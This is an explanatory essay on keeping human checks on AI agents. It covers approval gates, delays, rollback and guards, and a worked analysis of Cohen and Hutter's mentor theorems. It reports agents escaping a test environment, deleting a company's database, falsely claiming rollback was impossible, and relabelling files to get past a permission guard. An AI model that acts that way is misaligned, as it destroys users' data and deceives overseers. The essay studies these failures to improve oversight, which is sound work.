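He is also unconvinced by the 2024 warning from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition will force companies to stop reviewing AI decisions. Banks and hospitals could already work faster with less bureaucracy, but they accept the delay because a serious mistake would be worse. Physical work also usually limits how fast large projects can go. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes two years, a month of review adds only about 4 percent to the total time. The review may also improve the design,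 because people know things that nobody has written down.

In replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee said he expects people to learn the way lawyers did. After some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written documents without checking them, the profession learned to check. One reader objected that nobody wants a bodyguard who waits for permission. Lee accepted that armies will let machines make some fast decisions, but he expects generals to keep control of strategy.

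His example is convincing for factories, but it doesn't help Priya's company, whose agent can both decide on a payment and make it in under a minute. Learning from mistakes also works only if people discover them and can recover from the first few.

### Records and reversals

One clear advantage of agents over people is that a company can record everything an agent does. If Priya changes a bank account by mistake, her manager may have to ask her what she was thinking, and she may not remember. An agent's log can list every file it opened and every command it ran. No employer could replay several months of its employees' work, but Anthropic could search 141,000 records of its agents' work for breaches it hadn't known about.

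A log can't stop anything until someone reads it. Anthropic had records of the April breaches for about three months but searched them only after OpenAI's disclosure. The log also has to be accurate, so *Who Can Say No?* recommends having the system that monitors the agent, rather than the agent itself, write it.

Companies can often reverse an agent's work too, especially in software. This works less well in the accounts department, where Daniel can restore the supplier's old account number in seconds but can't recover the money by doing so.

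### What the facts of 2026 favour

Several facts fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Agents are still concentrated in software, which accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, while no other field made up more than a few percent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, exaggerates this, since the other fields together made up about half. Few of the actions were irreversible, and the European aviation regulator has put its rules for smaller crews on hold. Even Anthropic at first left its new default off for large business customers so that their administrators could review it.

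Software developers have adopted agents quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The rate of human review fell at the company that doubled its output, and many Claude Code users had stopped approving commands before the default changed. This supports Mowshowitz, because people gave up a check once it became the slowest part of the work. The OpenAI incident is evidence against relying too heavily on Lee's separate, restricted copies, since agents got out of a test environment that should have contained them. One of Lee's readers had already raised this objection.

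The permission experiment doesn't clearly support either side. Users gave up a human check, as Mowshowitz would expect, but its automatic replacement caught more than six times as many dangerous commands. What an organisation loses by removing a person therefore depends on how much that person was catching and what replaces them.

Software may also be a poor guide to what happens as agents move into other work. Programmers can test a change before release and restore the old version afterwards, so they can do without some human checks. In the sample where 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, nearly half the work was software development. If agents take over more payments, prescriptions and letters to customers, the irreversible share will probably rise, even if agents make no more mistakes.

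## What this means for guarantees of matching a human mentor

An agent that sends payments or fills prescriptions can't safely learn by trial and error, because some of its errors will be permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a strong version of this for agents that are certain to end up acting optimally, from whatever position they have reached, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so unless its environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, it will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. For a capable agent, losing that ability means losing many others too. The paper proposes letting a mentor explore instead.

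### An agent that expects the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that also has a mentor but is more cautious. The agent is a *reinforcement learner*, a program that learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. It assigns a probability to each of many *world-models*, hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives.

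At every step, the agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the lowest reward each policy would earn in any of these models, and picks the policy for which that reward is highest.

Suppose an agent has taken over from Priya, the accounts clerk, and receives a supplier's email requesting payment to a new bank account. In a simplified version with one decision, the agent might have these beliefs.

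| World-model | Probability | Value of paying now | Value of holding the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed requests are genuine | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Some come from thieves | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The supplier has closed down | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

If β is 0.95, the agent considers the first two models. The worst case is 0.1 for paying and 0.5 for holding, so it holds the payment. If β is 0.85, it considers only the first model and pays.

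Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can defer to the mentor, letting the mentor choose the action. To decide whether to defer, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result beats its own worst case by more than a random margin. For example, it might draw the first world-model and a mentor who phones the supplier before paying, which is worth 0.8, or 0.3 more than holding the payment. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15 percent probability of deferring. It always defers if every policy has a worst case of zero.

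### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Their Corollary 6 is that, in the limit, the agent's policy earns at least as much expected reward as the mentor's policy would from the same point onwards. Corollary 7 is that the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. Both hold with probability 1 if the true environment is among the agent's world-models, the mentor's actual policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, and the agent's rewards never fall below some fixed positive minimum. Neither result requires mistakes to be reversible.

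These results don't show how long any of this takes. After a million steps the agent might still do much worse than its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments. No computer could run this idealized agent unless its set of world-models were very simple. The agent may also never stop asking questions, even though the probability that it asks approaches zero. If it asked with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, it would ask about 14 times in the first million steps and would keep asking forever, more and more rarely.

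Theorem 11 concerns events that have never happened, such as a payment to an account that nobody has verified. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. If the event ever happens, the mentor will probably have chosen the action that caused it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a world-model that is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Before the event, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough for the agent to include the zero-reward model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

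For this to work, the agent must consider every world-model that runs within certain limits on computing time and memory, and the true one must be among them. A program within somewhat tighter limits must also be able to recognise the event from the history and the latest action. The probability that the agent never breaks the precedent is then at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*),

where *w* is the initial probability of the true world-model and *c* is the gloomy model's probability divided by the true one's. If *c* and *w* are both 0.01, β has to be 0.999999 for a 99 percent guarantee. With a β of 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest increasing *w* by having the mentor choose the actions for a while first.

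The theorem doesn't cover what the mentor does. To conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen, Cohen and Hutter add the condition that "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe".

### A record earned among colleagues

The mathematics can't justify this trust in the mentor, so a company would probably base it on the mentor's record. The objection that follows extends Cohen and Hutter's work and does not appear in it.

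Suppose the company makes Priya the agent's mentor. In her old job, she made a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 acts, but Daniel and the finance manager caught 95 percent of them. Her recorded rate of harm is therefore one act in 20,000. If the agent's payments go out at once, without Daniel or the manager checking them, Priya's choices will do harm in one act in 1,000, which is 20 times her recorded rate.

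The theorems are still true. Corollary 6 compares the agent and the mentor in the same environment, which is now an office without Daniel. An agent that does harm in one act out of 1,000 matches Priya in that office. The company is mistaken only if it expects the agent to match the record she earned with Daniel's help.

The guarantee permits the factor of 20 but does not predict it. The agent might learn to do better than Priya, and Priya might take more care once she knows that nobody will check her. But the agent may also make many more payments than she did. The guarantee applies to reward, so it limits harm only if the reward reflects the harm.

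The gap also affects Theorem 11. Suppose any one of these harmful mistakes would ruin the company, and the agent defers to Priya 1,000 times. The chance that she ruins the company is about 5 percent at her recorded rate and about 63 percent at her actual rate.

The objection is much weaker for disasters that nobody could cause by accident. Cohen and Hutter worry about an agent that seizes control of whatever measures its reward, perhaps by taking over a lot of infrastructure. They note that we might trust a mentor not to cause such failures by accident because they are so complex. Priya won't accidentally take over the power grid, even if Daniel is out of the office. Her colleagues matter for easy mistakes, like entering a wrong account number.

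### What a caught mistake teaches the agent

Interception also changes what the agent learns. Suppose Priya chooses the actions for the first year in the old office. One day she approves a payment without phoning the supplier, Daniel stops it, and the agent receives its usual reward. This refutes the world-model in which such an approval leads to zero reward forever. The approval now has a harmless precedent, so Theorem 11 no longer rules out the agent doing the same thing after Daniel has left.

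This is less worrying if the agent can see that Daniel has left. Approving an unverified payment *with nobody there to check it* is still unprecedented, and the theorem can cover that event too. But an agent that sees only emails and forms may be unable to tell whether Daniel is still there.

The formalism also assumes that an action has the same consequences whoever chooses it. That is false if Daniel still checks Priya's payments but not the agent's. The designers could treat a payment by Priya and a payment by the agent as different actions, but then her good results would be weak evidence about what happens when the agent pays.

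Corollary 12, which Cohen and Hutter call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", covers only actions that the mentor would never take. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes such an action, again provided that its computing limits are generous enough for it to recognise them. But Priya does occasionally skip the phone call. Even if she skips it only once in 1,000 times, the corollary doesn't rule out the agent skipping it every time.

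Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the agent does favour one of its mentor's actions. The mentor flips a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, which improves on the mentor. But suppose skipping the phone call makes payments more punctual, and Daniel has caught the resulting mistakes so far. If the reward depends on punctuality, the agent has the same reason to skip the call as to choose heads.

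### Steps and hours

Cohen and Hutter measure time in steps, which could be seconds or days. If each step is one payment, Corollary 6 compares the agent with a version of Priya who decides as fast as the agent does, and nobody has a record of how she performs at that speed.

Suppose nobody notices for four hours that a certain kind of payment is going wrong. Priya makes 20 payments an hour, so she makes 80 more in that time. An agent that makes one payment a second makes 14,400. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, Priya makes 0.08 further errors on average and the agent makes about 14, although their error rates per step are equal.

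Designers could fix much of this by making each step one second long and counting "do nothing" as an action. The agent would then have to match what Priya achieves in the same number of hours. However, the agent decides again at every step whether to defer to her, so it would have to defer hundreds of times in a row for her to phone a supplier.

### The whole office as the mentor

A defender of the theorems could reply that the mentor doesn't have to be one person. Cohen and Hutter assume very little about the mentor, so the company could use the whole office as the mentor. Whenever the agent deferred, Priya would phone the supplier, Daniel would check the form and the manager would sign. The mentor's real error rate would then be one in 20,000, and the agent would have to match it in the limit.

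I think this is the best reply, but it adds work and delay. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and defers on 2 percent of them, the office has 20 to review. At half an hour each, that takes ten hours of staff time a day, and some answers won't arrive until the manager signs on Tuesday.

The mentor also includes only the checks that come before an action, because a mentor only chooses actions. The Citigroup employee who noticed the $81 trillion credit ninety minutes after it posted couldn't have been part of one. Such employees are part of the environment, and the agent benefits from them only if the company keeps them there.

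Corollary 7 implies that the office will review a smaller and smaller share of requests. This is reasonable for the ideal agent, because by Corollary 6 its own policy approaches or exceeds the office's level. But a company would have to use an approximation, and it couldn't tell from the theorems when the approximation had become good enough. The agent would ask less often because it estimated that the office had little to add, and fewer reviews would mean fewer chances to discover that the estimate was wrong. If it deferred on 0.02 percent of requests, Daniel would see one every five days and might get out of practice.

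### Newer results on asking for help

Corollary 6 also compares only future performance. If the agent lets a thief bankrupt the company in its first week, Priya could do no better from then on, so the agent still counts as matching her. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard. It compares two complete runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor, and calls the difference in expected total reward the agent's *regret*. A bankruptcy that the mentor would have avoided therefore counts against the agent for the whole run.

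An agent can provably make both its average regret per step and its rate of asking the mentor for help approach zero, even when some errors are permanent. This result answers, under certain assumptions, a question that *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) left open. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks the mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen. It therefore needs a way to measure how similar two situations are, and what it learns in one must be a good guide to similar ones.

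Progress can be extremely slow in the worst case. The bound on total regret grows with the number of steps, *T*, as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. Other things equal, cutting the bound on average regret per step to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps if *n* is 1, and 10²² times as many if *n* is 10.

The stricter comparison doesn't make up for Daniel's absence. Both runs take place in the same environment, so if the agent works without him, the mentor does too. An agent could have zero regret and still make as many harmful mistakes as Priya would make alone.

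In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut concedes that measuring similarity perfectly is unrealistic. He describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It succeeded about 95 percent of the time, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then tested ways for the agent to recognise when it needed a mentor. Two simple methods did best, while several more sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects that those methods usually have to detect more obvious changes than a small coin in a new place. Daniel's absence could be even harder to detect if nothing in the emails or forms changes.

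Plaut also warns that people may respond too slowly to check every action, so an agent should do nothing, or something known to be safe, until help arrives. His later work with Liaw removes the mentor. Their agent can always abstain for a reward of zero, and it acts only in situations familiar enough to explore safely. This approach doesn't rely on a mentor's record, but it requires that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. That may not be true of payments, where one wrong digit can send the money to a stranger.

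### When the mentor faces something new

An agent that asks only about unfamiliar situations will tend, over time, to send its mentor the strangest cases. Suppose the mentor, Priya, makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 routine cases but in one of every 50 strange ones. If the agent asks her about 1,000 strange cases, she will make about 20 mistakes, rather than the one expected from her routine error rate.

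Mentors may also have to judge situations that nobody has faced before. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (December 2018), the AI safety writer Wei Dai argued that human values may fail outside familiar conditions, much as machine-learning systems do. AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, and their values might then give "essentially random answers". Such failures could happen even with AI systems that sincerely try to help, because the systems might find options people can't resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, while working out what people want.

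Dai's argument extends the concern about tempo from people's slips to their aims. Colleagues are less able to catch mistaken aims. Daniel can catch a wrong account number, but if everyone in the office hears the same persuasive case for a bad aim, he may be as mistaken as Priya.

The other problem is deliberate manipulation. An attacker can easily test whether it has worked by checking whether the target now believes or does what the attacker wants. Defence seems harder, because it is unclear how to distinguish manipulation from useful information. People could cut off all outside contact, but Dai thinks this would badly harm their moral development.

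Dai offers no measurements, and he accepts that new technologies and addictions would appear without AI. But if he is right, the theorems don't help. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent that does only as well as a mentor whose judgement has deteriorated still satisfies Corollary 6.

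## Building checks and delays for AI agents

A guarantee that an agent will match Priya does not replace Daniel, the wait until Tuesday, or the finance manager's signature. A company that wants those protections for its agent has to build them.

Without checks and delays, an agent can do great damage in one step. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, says a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered the data.

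### Approval for irreversible actions

The closest substitute for Daniel is a person who must approve certain steps before the agent takes them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. Priya's agent could read emails and draft forms freely, but would need Daniel's approval to change a supplier's bank account.

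*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests a gate on agents that users falsely accuse of a mistake. These agents often "repair" correct work by deleting or reverting it. The gate blocked destructive commands until the agent cited checkable evidence of a fault or the user confirmed a second time, and it reduced this over-correction by about 72 percent. A written instruction to find the same evidence, without enforcement, worked nearly as well.

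Approval takes people's attention. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to count how often different rules would have made the agent stop and ask for approval. They could trace a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of the runs.

| When the agent must ask | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attacks in which it would have asked (of 29) |
|---|---|---|
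| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Before actions that are hard to undo or could leak data it has read | 1,904 | 29 |

The first rule triggers the fewest approval requests but would have let 20 attacks through without one. The third rule outperforms the second only if a web visit counts as a possible leak. The replay used a single older model, and no person answered the requests. If people had rejected harmful actions at the same rate as testers in Anthropic's permission experiment rejected dangerous commands, they would have stopped about four of the 29.

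Someone also has to decide what happens when a request for approval goes unanswered. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposes that the agent should wait or stop if the deadline passes, and never treat a missed deadline as approval. An approval would also lapse if the action changed afterwards, so if Daniel approved a payment to one account number, the agent couldn't pay another. Naming a reviewer who has no time to review wouldn't satisfy the policy.

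### Delay with a right to cancel

A company could instead let the action go ahead after a day unless someone cancels it. The delay serves the same purpose as the night between Priya's form and Daniel's check. This takes less attention than approving each action, but the action goes ahead if nobody responds. If Daniel is ill for a week, every payment goes through, whereas a rule requiring his approval would have held them all up.

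After the PocketOS deletion, Railway broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Delays work well for deletions because a service can hide a database immediately and erase it two days later. The first customer who can't book a car will then raise the alarm while the data still exist. With a delayed payment, nothing looks wrong until the money has gone, so somebody has to read the list of pending payments.

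### Limits and staged release

Priya's typing speed already limits how fast she can work. A rate limit gives an agent a similar ceiling. In the example of a fault that nobody notices for four hours, capping the agent at 100 payments an hour would reduce its expected errors from about 14 to 0.4.

A spending limit caps the total loss. If the company can afford to lose €20,000 and staff check the account once a day, the limit could be €20,000 a day. For a three-day weekend when nobody checks the account, it would have to be about €6,700 a day. Such a limit will sometimes block legitimate payments at the end of a busy month. It also fails if ten agents with separate limits make the same mistake, or if, as at Knight Capital, the limit isn't connected to anything that can stop the process.

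Telling agents about a limit can change what they ask for. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity and the system cut every request above 30 down to 30. When agents needed less than 30 and had to maximise their own gain, they never asked for exactly 30 if the cap was hidden, but did so in 7 of 256 decisions if they could see it. When their goal was everyone's welfare, showing them the cap raised the number from 2 to 16. An instruction to request only what the task needed brought both numbers to zero. The effect is small, but it suggests that some agents will request the maximum they know is allowed, even when they need less.

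For AI agents, staged release replaces the period when a new clerk does small tasks under supervision. A company could let a new version of its agent handle only a few suppliers at first, just as CrowdStrike now releases its files in stages. All copies run on the same model, so a fault in the first copy is probably present in the others. But a small first stage will probably miss rare faults. If the agent mishandles one payment in 500, it has an 18 percent chance of doing so in its first 100 payments. The company would have to check about 1,500 payments for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, while suppliers outside the trial waited for the new version.

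### Rollback

People can often undo human errors because the consequences unfold slowly. Rollback is meant to make a fast agent's errors reversible too. The company using the agent saves its records before the agent acts and restores them if something goes wrong.

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A change of bank details can meet the first two requirements, but it fails the third once the bank has used the new details to send money.

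Restoring an old version can also destroy good work. In one set of tests, someone edited a file after an agent had, and restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merging program left the file for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. Anyone who checked only that the database matched its state before the agent acted would have called the rollback a success, because it matched exactly.

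*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after an agent has taken irreversible actions. Rollback can also cause problems for others, such as a shop that can't plan its stock because customers' agents may cancel any order. And a company that expects someone else to undo its agent's mistakes has less reason to prevent them, though an insurer could counter this by making the company pay the first part of each loss.

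### Which actions are irreversible?

Approval and delay take much less time if they apply only to irreversible actions, which made up 0.8 percent of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. If irreversible actions occur at random at that rate, about a third of 50-action tasks include at least one, and the rest could run without waiting. With a one-day wait before each action, every such task would take 50 days.

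These actions are hard to recognise in advance. Waghmare and Sufi defined five classes, from actions with no effect to irreversible ones, and classified 536 tools with the help of AI. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his ratings matched the first classification, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. Ratings can therefore differ often even when they use the same definitions, though this comparison doesn't show which ratings were right.

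An action can be harder to undo than its name suggests. Closing a browser tab, for example, can destroy an unsaved draft. In the tests, reopening the tab restored text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three browsers restored text from a more elaborate editor.

Agents can also be wrong about whether an action can be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a user's database and told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. *POLAR* (2026) tries to score how reversible an action is before the agent takes it, but the version it tests doesn't simulate everything the action would change.

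A cautious company can treat every unfamiliar action as irreversible, but then it will delay many harmless ones. Suppose an automatic filter recognises 90 percent of irreversible actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If 80 out of 10,000 actions were irreversible, the filter would hold 568 actions, 496 of them unnecessarily, and let eight irreversible ones through.

### Rules and guards in a simulated workplace

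In his main experiment, Abdullah X compared written rules with automatic guards. An agent working for an organisation called Alpha has a confidential file and a task. It can delegate the task to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only if someone approves or if the agent first removes sensitive material in an authorised way.

The Beta route earns 10 points. The internal route earns 10 at the lowest level of pressure, then 8, 5 and 2 as the pressure increases. An agent can always ask for approval and earn 9, so it loses at most one point by obeying the rule.

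The experiment combined six kinds of office work, four levels of pressure and four types of scenario to make 96 situations. It tested four language models in each situation under six arrangements, which gave 384 runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden transfer | Tasks completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule (constitutional prompt) | 0 | 365 |
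| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission (local guard) | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original restriction (provenance guard) | 0 | 367 |

When the agents' instructions did not restrict delegating to outsiders, forbidden transfers rose from none at the lowest pressure to 20.8 percent of runs at the highest. With no rule to break, the rise shows that the agents pursued points, not that they disobeyed.

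The local guard failed when an agent relabelled or reformatted the file, because doing so could change the file's current permission to "allowed". All 22 transfers happened in scenarios with this loophole, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, made 18 of them. The provenance guard checked the original restriction instead of the new permission.

The two zeros in the table have different causes. Under the detailed written rule, no agent attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the provenance guard, agents attempted forbidden transfers in 51 runs, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those runs, the agent then completed the task in a permitted way. An operator who saw only the zero might credit the agent, as Ben's employer might credit Ben, and then use the agent somewhere without the guard.

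The experiment can't show whether written rules or guards work better in general. The detailed rule stated that relabelling does not lift a restriction, while the instructions agents received about the local guard specified which permission it would check. Abdullah X also built in the loophole to see whether agents would use it. Only one agent made decisions in each run, it had at most six steps, and nobody tried to trick it. A malicious email might persuade an agent to ignore a written rule, but its wording couldn't influence a guard that only looks up a record. Zero transfers in 384 runs is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 percent.

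A guard also stops only the faults its designers thought to check for. Zabolotnii tested a set of automatic checks for coding agents on 79 faults that another company's model had written without seeing the checks, and the checks missed 35.

### AI managers and AI reviewers

An AI manager costs less than a human colleague but may share the agent's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop in the company's office. At first it worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. After Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, discounts fell by about 80 percent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though each one gave up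 the full price of a sale.

Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic found procedures more useful than the manager, Cash. The procedures required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before it made an offer. Its prices went up and its customers waited longer, but its offers became more realistic. Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions, so we can't tell how much the procedures contributed on their own. Still, it makes sense that they helped more than Cash did, because looking up a supplier's price gives an agent information it didn't have, while asking a copy of itself may not.

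An AI reviewer could also recognise when a person should look at a decision. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, calls an error *silent* if the system acts on it without alerting anyone. He built a system that reaches a decision in separate steps, challenges its own conclusion and then determines whether a person must review the decision before it takes effect. He tested it on 11 appeals against health insurers that had refused to approve treatment.

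Seck's case-by-case results show nine correct decisions, and the system referred both of its errors to a person. Two simpler systems got five and four cases right and referred none of their errors. (His summary counts one more correct decision for each system.)

The simpler systems had no way to refer a case, so they could not flag their errors for review. Seck's system referred seven of the 11 cases, including both that it got wrong. A random seven would include both errors 38 percent of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the system can detect its own errors. The reviewer would also have to spot the error in each referred case. On the appeals that Seck timed, the system took between five and eight minutes, compared with less than a minute and a half for the simpler ones, but the extra time hardly matters if the decision can wait a day.

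### Why operators shorten delays

Suppose Priya takes two hours to handle a request and an agent takes one minute. If the company holds every payment for 24 hours so that someone can notice an error, the supplier waits about 26 hours with Priya and 24 with the agent. The delay removes most of the gain in speed but not the saving in labour, so a company that bought the agent to save Priya's time loses less than one that bought it to pay suppliers faster.

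An agent can continue with other work while it waits for an answer about a held action, as in the design that *Right to History* (2026) describes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the held action and re-evaluating them before they run. One reason it gives is that a bottleneck encourages organisations to reduce oversight.

They may do so even when a delay is worth its cost. The operator pays for it every day but rarely sees it prevent a loss. Suppose holding payments costs €30 a day, or about €11,000 a year, and prevents a €200,000 loss once every ten years. On average, the delay saves €20,000 a year. But if other people would bear half of that loss, it saves the operator only €10,000 a year, less than it costs. PocketOS's outage, for instance, presumably also hurt the car rental businesses that relied on its software.

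### Checks that the operator does not control

An operator can't shorten a delay that someone else imposes. Railway can delay a deletion even if a customer has given its agent every permission, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment. Proposals for shared infrastructure would extend this idea with identifiers that link each agent to a responsible person or company. Services could also give agents a separate channel and close it in an emergency while people continued to use their own. Common procedures would let victims report incidents and ask for a reversal.

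In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that private companies are currently well placed to provide most of what agents need, though governments may still have important roles. Companies have a reason to build tools that make agents more useful, but less reason to offer ways to undo agents' actions, because a shop that must undo a sale loses the revenue. Governments could require companies to offer them. American law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments.

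People or agents from other organisations could also review an agent's work. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* proposes this for scientific papers written by agents. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, use different families of models, and they would record their judgements before seeing one another's. Because agents can produce papers faster than anyone can check them, operators would have to earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers. This requirement might encourage superficial reviews, so the reviews might also need to be checked.

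The author, Petter Törnberg, runs a journal that uses several of these rules, but he doesn't yet offer evidence that they work. He proposes testing them by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules.

Outside review takes time and may require access to confidential files. Reviewers also need the power to stop the process they are reviewing. The tribunals that heard Robodebt cases lacked that power and could help only one claimant at a time.
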